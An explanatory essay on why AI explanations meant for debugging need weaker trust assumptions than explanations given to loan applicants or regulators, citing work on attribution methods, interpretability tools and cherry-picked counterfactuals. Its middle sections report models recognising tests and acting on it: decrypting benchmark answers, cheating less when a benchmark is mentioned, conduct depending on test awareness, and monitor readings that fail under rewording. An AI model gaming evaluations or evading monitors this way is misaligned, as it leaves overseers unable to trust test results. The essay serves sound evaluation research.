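# Why a debugging tool and an accountability tool need different trust assumptions

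## What is the difference between explaining a model to its developers and to outsiders?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produced a particular output, or of how it works in general. People need explanations because nobody writes the rules of a modern model by hand. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, and there can be billions of them. Reading the weights doesn't show why a given input led to a given output. Researchers therefore developed methods for producing explanations, at first mainly for themselves. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues point out in *ExpProof* (2025) that explanations started out as a debugging tool, and that researchers and regulators only later proposed them as a way to show outsiders that a model is fair.

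Suppose a bank's loan model refuses an applicant, and an engineer at the bank suspects that the model is broken. She runs an explanation method, sees that the applicant's postcode accounted for most of the decision, and wonders whether something is wrong with the training data. Nobody at the bank gains if the explanation misleads her, and she will probably find out if it does. She can change the postcode and run the model again, or retrain it without postcodes and see which refusals disappear.

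The applicant in the same case receives a letter from the bank that gives low income as the reason for the refusal, and he wants to know whether he can contest it. He cannot rerun the model. He has only the one decision and the letter, which comes from the bank he would be contesting. The bank may have used the same software for him as for its engineer, but he has to take far more on trust than the engineer does.

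In this example, the bank is the provider, the party that trained or runs the model and supplies the explanation. The applicant is the recipient, and a regulator or the general public can also be a recipient. An auditor is a third party who examines the model or the explanation on behalf of recipients.

How much an auditor can find depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access also lets an auditor inspect the weights and the internal activity that an input produces, and retrain the model slightly to see what surfaces. A separate category covers material around the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The engineer has all of these kinds of access, while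 the applicant has less than black-box access because he saw one output for one input and cannot try another.

An advantage of black-box access, stressed in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), is that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor is testing the same system that customers use. This condition is a trust assumption, a term from security engineering. In *Security Requirements Engineering*, Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) use it for an explicit or implicit choice to trust some part of a system to behave as expected. Their example is the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Most security analysts leave the compiler out of their analysis, yet the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in his Turing Award lecture that a compiler can insert a trapdoor into the programs it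 builds. Haley and colleagues argue that every security proof or argument contains some trust assumptions, at the very least that whatever the analyst left out will do no harm.

For explanations, a trust assumption can be defined more narrowly as a statement about who is behaving honestly, without which the conclusion does not follow from the evidence. The applicant has a letter that gives low income as the reason for the refusal, and he would like to conclude that low income caused it. By itself, the letter is evidence only of what the bank chose to write, so he must also assume that the bank applied a sound method to the model that really made the decision, and then reported what it found.

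### The kinds of explanation

Many of the methods used on credit and hiring models produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure constructs after the model has made its decision. If a model is simple enough, such as a short table of points for income and debts, a person can read its rules directly instead.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in a decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A feature's share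 is the average change in the output when that feature is added, over all the orders in which the features could be added. SHAP has to represent a feature as absent, for instance by substituting the value of a reference applicant. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) sets out several ways to do this, which can give different numbers for the same decision.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is denied a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000, with all other inputs the same. Ideally the change is the smallest one that works, but Wachter and colleagues think that offering several different changes will often help the applicant more, since he may be able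 to act on only some of them. They recommend counterfactual explanations partly because the bank can provide them without disclosing the model's internal workings.

Other explanations start from a language model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Many researchers believe that a model represents more concepts than it has places to put them, so a single number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the activations using a few features from a very large set, then rebuilds the original numbers from those features. People then label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. The extra network may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that some of a model's own units give as sparse a description as a sparse autoencoder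 does.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, skips the labelling. In the method *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes, one copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and the two are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), this gives engineers fluent English about the model's internal state without human annotation. All of these tools require access to activations, so an outsider without it has to rely on the provider's report of which features it found.

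Chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. A model that assesses loan files might write that the applicant's debts are high for his income and then recommend refusal. Anyone to whom the provider shows this text can read it without a separate method. But the text is itself an output of the model and may not match the computation that produced the answer. Casper and colleagues cite research on a similar kind of text, the reasons that language models give when asked to explain a decision, which tend not to be faithful to how the model reached it.

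### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

The engineer and the applicant stand on two sides of a distinction that Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, brought into the debate. In a cooperative context provider and recipient both want the explanation to be accurate. Debugging is the plainest case and scientific discovery another. They include medicine "to a degree": a company that builds software to detect skin cancer will work closely with the doctors who use it, and has every reason to give them helpful explanations. (It might be less forthcoming with a patient who sues.)

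In an adversarial context, the parties' interests conflict, and the provider of an explanation may gain if the recipient is misled. Bordt and colleagues give examples of decisions about individuals, such as loan and job applications, university admissions, bail and sentencing. A bank that must explain why it refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, at worst to prove discrimination in court. The bank therefore has an incentive to give an explanation that nobody can contest, whether or not it is true. This incentive makes the context adversarial even if the bank is honest, and an honest bank may send the same letter as a dishonest one.

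Not everyone agrees that a bank's interests conflict with those of its loan applicants. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers interviewed experts about explanations under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, using a bank and its clients as the case. Some saw "conflicts in many dimensions" and others saw none, with a slight tendency towards no conflict. One thought that a simple, well-framed explanation could resolve conflicts of interest. This is a fair objection to treating every refusal letter as hostile, and in most refusals the bank probably has nothing to hide. But an applicant needs the explanation most when the bank does have something to hide, and he cannot tell from the letter whether it does.

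The methods come largely from the cooperative side. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Feature attribution was by far the most popular technique, and the most common users were engineers checking their own models, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Few explanations reached the people affected by the decisions. The interviews are old for this field, but *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of news recommendation engineers, still cites them to support the point that engineers use these tools mainly for debugging and model development.

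Engineers can use an imperfect explanation tool because they have other ways to check its results. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, had a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but it was right 69.0% of the time on a fresh collection of web pages, against 57.3% for the first classifier. The better score on new pages was evidence that the explanation had identified a real fault, so nobody had to trust LIME or anyone else about it.

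### Why the applicant needs a true explanation

Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help the person who receives it understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. Regulators also hope that explanations will build trust in AI systems. Bordt and colleagues argue that all these aims require the explanation to be true.

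The argument about trust starts from how people deal with human experts. If a doctor makes a decision we dislike, we ask for reasons and compare them with what we know, or ask another doctor about them. Over the years we learn whose reasons are reliable. This works because we can test the reasons and because the doctor, who will see us again, loses something by giving bad ones. A loan applicant usually has neither advantage. He gets one letter that he cannot test, and the bank doesn't risk losing his trust if the letter is false, because it never had to earn it.

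A wrong explanation might waste an afternoon of an engineer's time, but for an applicant contesting a decision it can be worse than no explanation. If the decision depended on his postcode and the letter cites his income, he will bring payslips and lose an argument about income when he might have won one about postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. He may also spend two years raising his salary to £45,000, apply again, and be refused because of his postcode. Even then he will not know that the first letter was false, because the bank may have changed its model since.

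### What accountability adds

People who demand explanations from banks or AI companies usually want to hold someone to account, not just to get information. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

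For Bovens, that last element distinguishes being held to account from merely handing out information. The consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act. Publishing information is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it does not ensure that any particular forum will examine the information. By this standard, the bank's letter is at most a beginning. The applicant can read it but has no power to question the bank about its model, though a court or a financial regulator might.

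The actor here is the bank, which has to justify its choice of data, its purchase or construction of the model, and its decision to let the model refuse people. An explanation of the model is one piece of evidence about that conduct. Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot work out who answers for it. Lending by model seems prone to this problem because it involves data suppliers, software vendors, engineers and loan officers.

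The threat of consequences gives accountability its force, but it also gives the actor a reason to slant the account. An engineer debugging a model faces no forum and has no such reason. The threat can also encourage honesty if the forum punishes false accounts more severely than bad conduct, but this requires the forum to recognise a false account, which is hard when the model is complicated.

### Honest error, interest, and the model itself

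An explanation can be wrong even when no one intends to mislead. Bordt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model trained on data such as age and blood pressure. An explanation method might attribute a patient's disease to age when the real cause was smoking, because the data contain nothing about smoking. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, a newer method, natural language autoencoders, produces descriptions that include verifiably false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training does not make these claims rarer. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* cites a finding that data scientists often over-trust and misuse their explanation tools. Honest errors like these don't tend to favour the provider, and someone who can test the explanation can find many of them.

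Errors that come from a provider's self-interest favour the provider. The bank could give a false explanation, or choose the one that suits it from several defensible explanations. Yadav and colleagues warn that it could also use one model for the decisions and another for the explanations, which is easy as long as the models are secret. More testing by the bank doesn't help the applicant, because the bank controls the tests. Even an outside auditor may be misled, because, as Casper and colleagues note, developers who know what a black-box test contains can adjust the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

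Even if the provider is honest and the engineers are competent, what a model writes about itself may not match what goes on inside it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an example from earlier research. A simple classifier that read a language model's internal activity could predict whether the model's answer was correct, while the model's written confidence gave almost no information about it. A bank that passed on a language model's stated reasons for a refusal could mislead an applicant in good faith.

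An explanation can mislead its recipient because of the provider's interests, an honest error, or the model's own behaviour. Assuming that the provider is honest rules out only the first. The engineer doesn't need to assume this, though the other two can still mislead her. The applicant is exposed to all three, and so is a regulator reading an AI company's report on the internals of its latest model. For each kind of explanation, they need to work out what they must believe about the provider before they can learn anything from it.

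## How reliable must an explanation be to help a developer?

An engineer looking for a fault uses an explanation to decide what to test next. If it points to the wrong cause, the test comes back negative and she loses what the test cost. How often the explanation has to be right therefore depends on the cost of a test. Suppose one lead in ten is right and each test costs $2. On average, she will spend $20 on ten tests to find the cause. That is much less than a day of her time costs, so a tool that is wrong nine times out of ten can still save money.

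This arithmetic fails if the test can't separate a right lead from a wrong one, or if the developer could find equally good leads without the tool. A developer who can guess the cause one time in ten by reading the model's output gains nothing from a tool that is right just as often, and she loses the time she spends running it.

### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

A developer can quickly test an explanation of a language model's behaviour by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, an automated system that runs thousands of such tests. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first parameter, then adds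 the second, so inputs of 10 and 2 return numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that the function returns 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

The system renamed the parameters to a and b, left the rest of the code unchanged, and sampled 30 more responses. Only one contained the error. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also produced the error, while multiplier and offset did not. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. An engineer can accept this explanation without trusting whoever proposed it, because she can rename the parameters herself and check the results.

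CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) works in four steps. It first runs the model under study on a large set of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then reads the responses, flags behaviour that looks unexpected, and writes a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the response gives the wrong range. The question stays fixed from then on.

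In the third step, the investigator proposes causes and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt and samples a new batch of responses. A separate model answers the fixed question for every response, so the rates before and after the edit are comparable. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

A complete investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating models, excluding the cost of running the model under study. In the more thorough version, the 10 to 15 experiments cost a total of 96 cents, and screening and checking account for the rest.

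At these prices, an investigator that is often wrong can still be useful. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the finished explanations to be partly incorrect or to miss an important cause, and they don't treat them as ground truth. They rely only on the measured effects of the edits, which hold regardless of which model proposed the edits. A cheaper investigator, Qwen3.5-397B, completed successful investigations at less than a tenth of the cost.

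Editing the prompt shows which parts of it the behaviour depends on, but not how the model computes its answer or which training data caused the behaviour. For that, developers have turned to tools that read the model's activations.

### Do tools that read activations give better leads?

Karvonen and colleagues used their finished experiments to test three such tools. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The true claims came from edits that had moved the rate by at least 50 points, and the false ones from edits that had moved it by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, since the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

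In one condition the predictor had only the transcript. In the others it could also call a tool up to five times. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. The models studied were Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Qwen3-8B.

No tool improved on the transcript for either model. The table gives the scores for Gemma on 1,294 claims, including those of two other predictors. A score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

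| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did much worse with two of the tools. The researchers also varied the number of calls and the number of text positions each call covered, and left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings, but none of this produced a gain.

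The tool outputs did affect the predictor's answers and sometimes improved them. In one case, a user pasted in code reconstructed from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly described one expression as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising. At first, the predictor attributed this error to the surrounding code. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned preventing optimisation at every point and never mentioned the surrounding code. This correctly pointed to an association that Gemma had memorised.

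In another case the descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch tend to set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called xqc. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

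Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out over the whole set. The outputs nearly always covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The natural language autoencoder produced an explicit statement of cause and effect for three of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

This result might not matter much to an engineer working on the Twitch case, who could change the default and see the behaviour disappear. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can sample from the model can do this, so nobody needs a tool to predict the outcome. They had to forbid the predictor from altering the prompt or the activations, because doing so would have revealed the answer. Their test therefore leaves out some of the most useful things a developer can do with access to the weights. It also covers only behaviours that have a clear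 cause in the prompt and appear in at least 30% of responses. The same kinds of tools have helped in experiments on models with deliberately concealed traits, possibly because the training that implants such a trait leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt.

Defenders of the tools could also reply that the tools only need to suggest possible causes, since experiments can decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the team behind the natural language autoencoder used it this way. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool led the team to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. An engineer could confirm such a lead by repairing the data and retraining the model.

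To see whether the tool had been necessary, Karvonen and colleagues described each of the four behaviours, without its cause, to two Claude models that predated the publication, and asked each for five guesses at the cause. For every model and case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, but the result suggests that for everyday faults an engineer with a transcript and a capable language model already has leads about as good as the tools would give her. The tools are probably more useful when she has a million transcripts and doesn't know which to read, or when no edit to the prompt can isolate the cause she suspects.

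She can also ask the model itself. Researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether its verdict on an online dispute would have been different had the user not stated an opinion first. Before special training, its answer was always yes, which made it useless. After training on 36,824 claims with known outcomes, its answer was yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it had not. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same kind of data about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. Qwen seems to have learned from the record of its past behaviour, as an outsider could, and its answers about itself need testing like any other lead.

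### Average cases and worst cases

The CHIVE scores measure average-case accuracy, or how often a prediction is right over a collection of fairly ordinary prompts. Worst-case accuracy is how wrong an explanation can be on any input in some range, including one somebody chose because the explanation fails on it. A tool can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the worst case for sparse autoencoders and for transcoders, which are related networks that imitate the output of one part of a layer. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles, replaced one word with a synonym from a lexical database, and compared the most active features before and after. Since the meaning had barely changed, these features should ideally have stayed much the same.

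The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the 20 most active features in each case. It divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one of them, so identical lists score 1. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features contain 30 different features, so their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the overlap after a one-synonym change averaged 0.37 across the layers and was 0.27 at the worst layer, where about 8 or 9 of 20 features matched. The overlap was higher for Google's Gemma 2 2B, at 0.78 on average and 0.62 at the worst layer, where about 15 of 20 matched. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, Gemma's overlap fell to 0.54 on average and 0.33 at the worst layer.

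These numbers come from a deliberate search for the worst case, so a typical synonym probably does less damage. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for the altered sentences, drew a box around them, and searched inside the box for the point where the features changed most. That point might not correspond to any sentence a person could type. But the search may also have missed worse points.

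One demonstration on Gemma 2 2B used a sentence asking how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. The permitted change was from "someone" to "somebody". At the word "culture" in the original sentence, four of the eight most active features had biology-related labels, such as cellular processes and mould growth. All four had dropped out of the top eight at the point the search found. A safety reviewer who relied on the labels would have had little reason to stop the request.

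Some of the instability comes from the model rather than the autoencoder. Ladner and Althoff report that GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the one-synonym substitutions, and an accurate description of the model should change when its behavior does. Stability alone is also not enough. They point out that an autoencoder that showed the same harmless features for every input would have a perfect overlap score but reveal nothing about the model.

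For this reason they also calculated how far the autoencoder's reconstruction could differ from the real activations, using software that analyzes every point in the box at once. Retraining a GPT-2 autoencoder with this calculation in mind reduced the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would stay in the top 20 at every point in the box.

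An engineer who only wants leads can tolerate an unreliable explanation. She can look at the features for several versions of a sentence, form a guess, and test it on the model. If the features for one sentence were misleading, she has wasted a test.

A company that promises its monitor will catch every request about growing pathogens needs more reliable readings than a developer does, because a single failure breaks the promise and some people will look for one. Suppose the monitor misreads the features for one wording in a hundred. An engineer who uses the same readings to find bugs loses one test in a hundred. Someone who needs just one forbidden request to get through can try a thousand wordings and expect about ten to succeed.

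### Confirming a cause by intervention

Developers with access to the weights can also test a lead by altering the activations directly. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company's *System Card* (2026) introduced in April as its most capable model to date. The researchers wanted to know whether the model recognised that it was being tested, even when it didn't say so in writing, and whether this affected its behaviour.

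*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers looked for signs of test awareness in the model's activations, then suppressed the directions, or patterns of activity, that accompany it. Misaligned behaviour increased, especially cooperation with people who were trying to misuse the model. If test awareness had not been affecting the model's behaviour, suppressing it should have made no difference.

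Here researchers used the internal reading to find a lead and the intervention to test it. Suppressing a direction may also disturb other things in the model, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret unless researchers compare it with the effect of suppressing an unrelated direction. But the finding gave Anthropic a reason to discount some of its own test results, because the model's good conduct had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

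Anthropic used the same model's internal features to find transcripts worth reading. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during training and used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, test awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). A false alarm from such a pipeline wastes a few minutes of someone's reading time. *Overview*, a summary of the whole card, reports that the researchers linked patterns for positive emotions to more impulsive actions and patterns for negative emotions to more caution.

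### When the model recognises the test

The Mythos Preview result shows that the engineer's method depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. If it doesn't, she can't rely on her tests to learn how it behaves in use. She can run whatever tests she likes, and she and her colleagues all want an accurate explanation, but their honesty doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way in both settings.

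Some models recognise when they are being tested and act on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases from a benchmark that measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. A developer who saw only the score would have taken those answers as evidence of skill at searching.

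Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. The *Overview* reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test.

The critique *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives figures for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each of the model's audit transcripts, and a judge then scored the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

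cheema's complaint is that the system card gives little or no estimate of what the awareness does to the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. There is a further reason for caution about the 43%. The score depends on connecting an internal state to a choice, and this is the kind of link that Karvonen and colleagues rarely found in the output of their tools. They give unspoken test awareness as an example of the harder cases for which their negative result matters most, because no simple edit to the prompt can settle whether it drove the behaviour.

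Editing the prompt can at least show what happens when it openly mentions a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task over a couple of days, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

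Suppose an engineer finds that a model cheats on coding tasks, traces this to some faulty training examples, removes them and retrains. She runs her tests again and the model rarely cheats. She may have found the cause, or the new model may be better at telling her tests from real work. Checking its written reasoning for mentions of a test will help only if training hasn't discouraged the model from writing them down. She could repeat the test on prompts taken from real use, or suppress the test-awareness directions as Anthropic did, though how well that works depends on how well her tools can locate them.

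Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If it is, some fixes that engineers confirmed in testing may not hold once customers use the model.

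## Why can a provider choose the explanation that suits it?

An engineer who gets two conflicting explanations of a model's decision can test both on the model, but a loan applicant gets only the explanation the bank chooses. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank has a great deal of freedom in this choice, because a complicated model's decisions usually have no single correct explanation.

Suppose a model combines income, postcode and dozens of other inputs, and the effect of each depends on the values of the others. Asking how much of a refusal came from income is a little like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The bank could make the question precise in several sensible ways. It could check how the score responds to a small change in income, which is roughly what LIME measures, or compare the applicant with other people, as SHAP does. It could also retrain the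 model without income, or calculate how far the applicant's income would have to rise to change the decision. For a complicated model, these procedures give different answers, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that even an expert who examined the model closely could not find one true reason for the refusal.

Some statements about the model are still plainly true or false. If the bank writes that an income of £45,000 would have got him the loan, someone with access to the model could check by entering £45,000. But many such statements can be true at once, and the bank picks which to send. Researchers can also rule out explanation methods that are clearly broken, such as those whose output doesn't depend on the model. Bordt and colleagues see no way to call any one of the remaining methods more correct than another.

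The bank can influence the explanation by choosing the method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model, and the data it compares the applicant with.

### The method

Bordt and colleagues trained a model on data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model was right for 87% of people in the test set. They then explained its prediction for one person with four methods: two versions of SHAP, LIME, and attributions from DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactual explanations. The results differed widely. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE attributed the largest share to capital gains. On more recent census data, SHAP and LIME gave similar attributions for some people and completely different ones for others.

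Counterfactual methods can also give different explanations for the same decision. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou ran a range of them on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the value of the applicant's other investments, another changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and a third changed all fourteen features, including sex. By switching between algorithms, a lender could include any of the features in the explanation.

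### The settings

Whoever runs LIME chooses how many altered copies of the input to make and how quickly a copy loses influence as it gets further from the original. The second setting defines the neighbourhood in which the explanation should match the model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that however well a simple explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best simple explanation of the whole model. LIME also makes its copies at random, so a provider that dislikes an explanation can run LIME again and may get a different one.

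Counterfactual methods give a provider even more choice. On the German Credit data, which describes each applicant by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every applicant. The bank needs some criterion for choosing among them, and it can look at the explanations before it settles on one.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) contains an invented example in which a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 asks why a bank refused her a loan. One counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan if she were a man earning €28,000, and another is that she would have got it if she were 31 and had a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

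If the bank prefers the explanation that changes the fewest features, it will choose the one that mentions gender, which changes two features while the other changes three. If it instead scales all the features from 0 to 1 and prefers the explanation closest to her actual details, it will choose the one about the permanent job, which is at a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the other. Both criteria are standard. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as returning an explanation that the provider's own criterion does not rank first, but a bank that announces its criterion after choosing can make almost any choice appear to rank first.

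A setting can also have a good justification and still hide something. DiCE lets its user list the features that an explanation may change. A bank that wants to give applicants useful advice might reasonably leave out sex, because they can't act on it. Goethals and colleagues point out that no explanation will then reveal discrimination by sex.

### The shape of the model

A model that accepts or refuses applicants divides all possible applicants into two regions, and the border between them is its decision boundary. With dozens of features, many boundaries fit the available data about equally well. Explanations depend on where the boundary runs, partly because many explanation methods test the model on combinations of features that few real people have. Two models can agree about nearly all real applicants but behave quite differently on these unusual inputs.

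Bordt and colleagues show how much this matters using medical and credit data. To predict diabetes progression, they trained a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The models were 71% and 74% accurate and agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even when they agreed on a patient, SHAP could give different attributions for each model. On the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for a typical applicant using one model still worked on another model of similar accuracy.

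The choice of model can even remove a type of explanation. On data about breast tumours, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest with a similar error rate had none. In another test on the same data, Bordt and colleagues compared SHAP attributions from a model with 96% accuracy and a model trained on random labels, which had only 36% accuracy. The two sets were so similar that a patient who saw only the attributions would have struggled to tell which model had learned anything about tumours.

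A bank can get a different explanation without changing the type of model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses both annual income and debt-to-income ratio. The two are strongly correlated, so the model can get much of the same information from either. If the bank retrains the model on the same data with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training), SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. The researchers found this kind of instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

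They also proved that no method can avoid it entirely. When features are correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so a ranking that reflects each model must change from one model to the next. It can stay stable only by leaving some features tied. They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 models, which brings reversals below 1% but reports interchangeable features as equally important. This helps someone who wants to know what the data support. The applicant, however, wants to know about the one model that refused him, and the average may not describe it.

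### The comparison data

SHAP explains how an applicant's score differs from the average score of a comparison group, called the reference data. For a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison group's average for that feature.

Suppose a model scores applicants by their income in thousands, minus 10 points if they belong to group 1. An applicant in group 1 who earns 40 therefore scores 30. Half the population is in group 1 and half is in group 0. The average income is 50 overall and 45 in group 1, so it is 55 in group 0.

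| Comparison group | Average score | Attribution to income | Attribution to group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 45 | 40 − 50 = −10 | −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5 |
| Group 1 only | 35 | 40 − 45 = −5 | −10 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Group 0 only | 55 | 40 − 55 = −15 | −10 × (1 − 0) = −10 |

Every row is correct. In each, the two attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score of 30 and the comparison group's average score, as SHAP requires. Whichever row the bank reported, it could prove that it had done the calculation properly.

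Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 35. The applicant would have scored 40 and got the loan if he had the same income but belonged to group 0. But if the bank compares him only with others in group 1, it can report that his group contributed nothing to the refusal. It could also argue that this comparison is fairer because it sets him beside similar people. Bordt and colleagues built a similar example with two groups, in which changing the comparison data moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other. They add that credit lending has no clear criteria for choosing these data.

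### What a provider can gain

None of these choices requires the bank to state anything false. Researchers have also built models that make biased decisions, but standard explanation methods make them look unbiased. A bank that wants to hide something may not need such a model.

A provider may also have motives other than hiding discrimination. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warned early on that explanations which highlight a few features give decision makers unchecked power. Goethals and colleagues take up an example from that paper, in which a lender offers credit at different interest rates. The lender can tell an applicant what to change to qualify for the rate that earns it the most, and leave out the changes that would have qualified the applicant for a lower rate. A lender could also give easy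 advice to the customers it wants and tell the others to double their income. The model might treat both groups alike, so a test of the model alone would not find the unfairness.

### Could a regulator fix the method?

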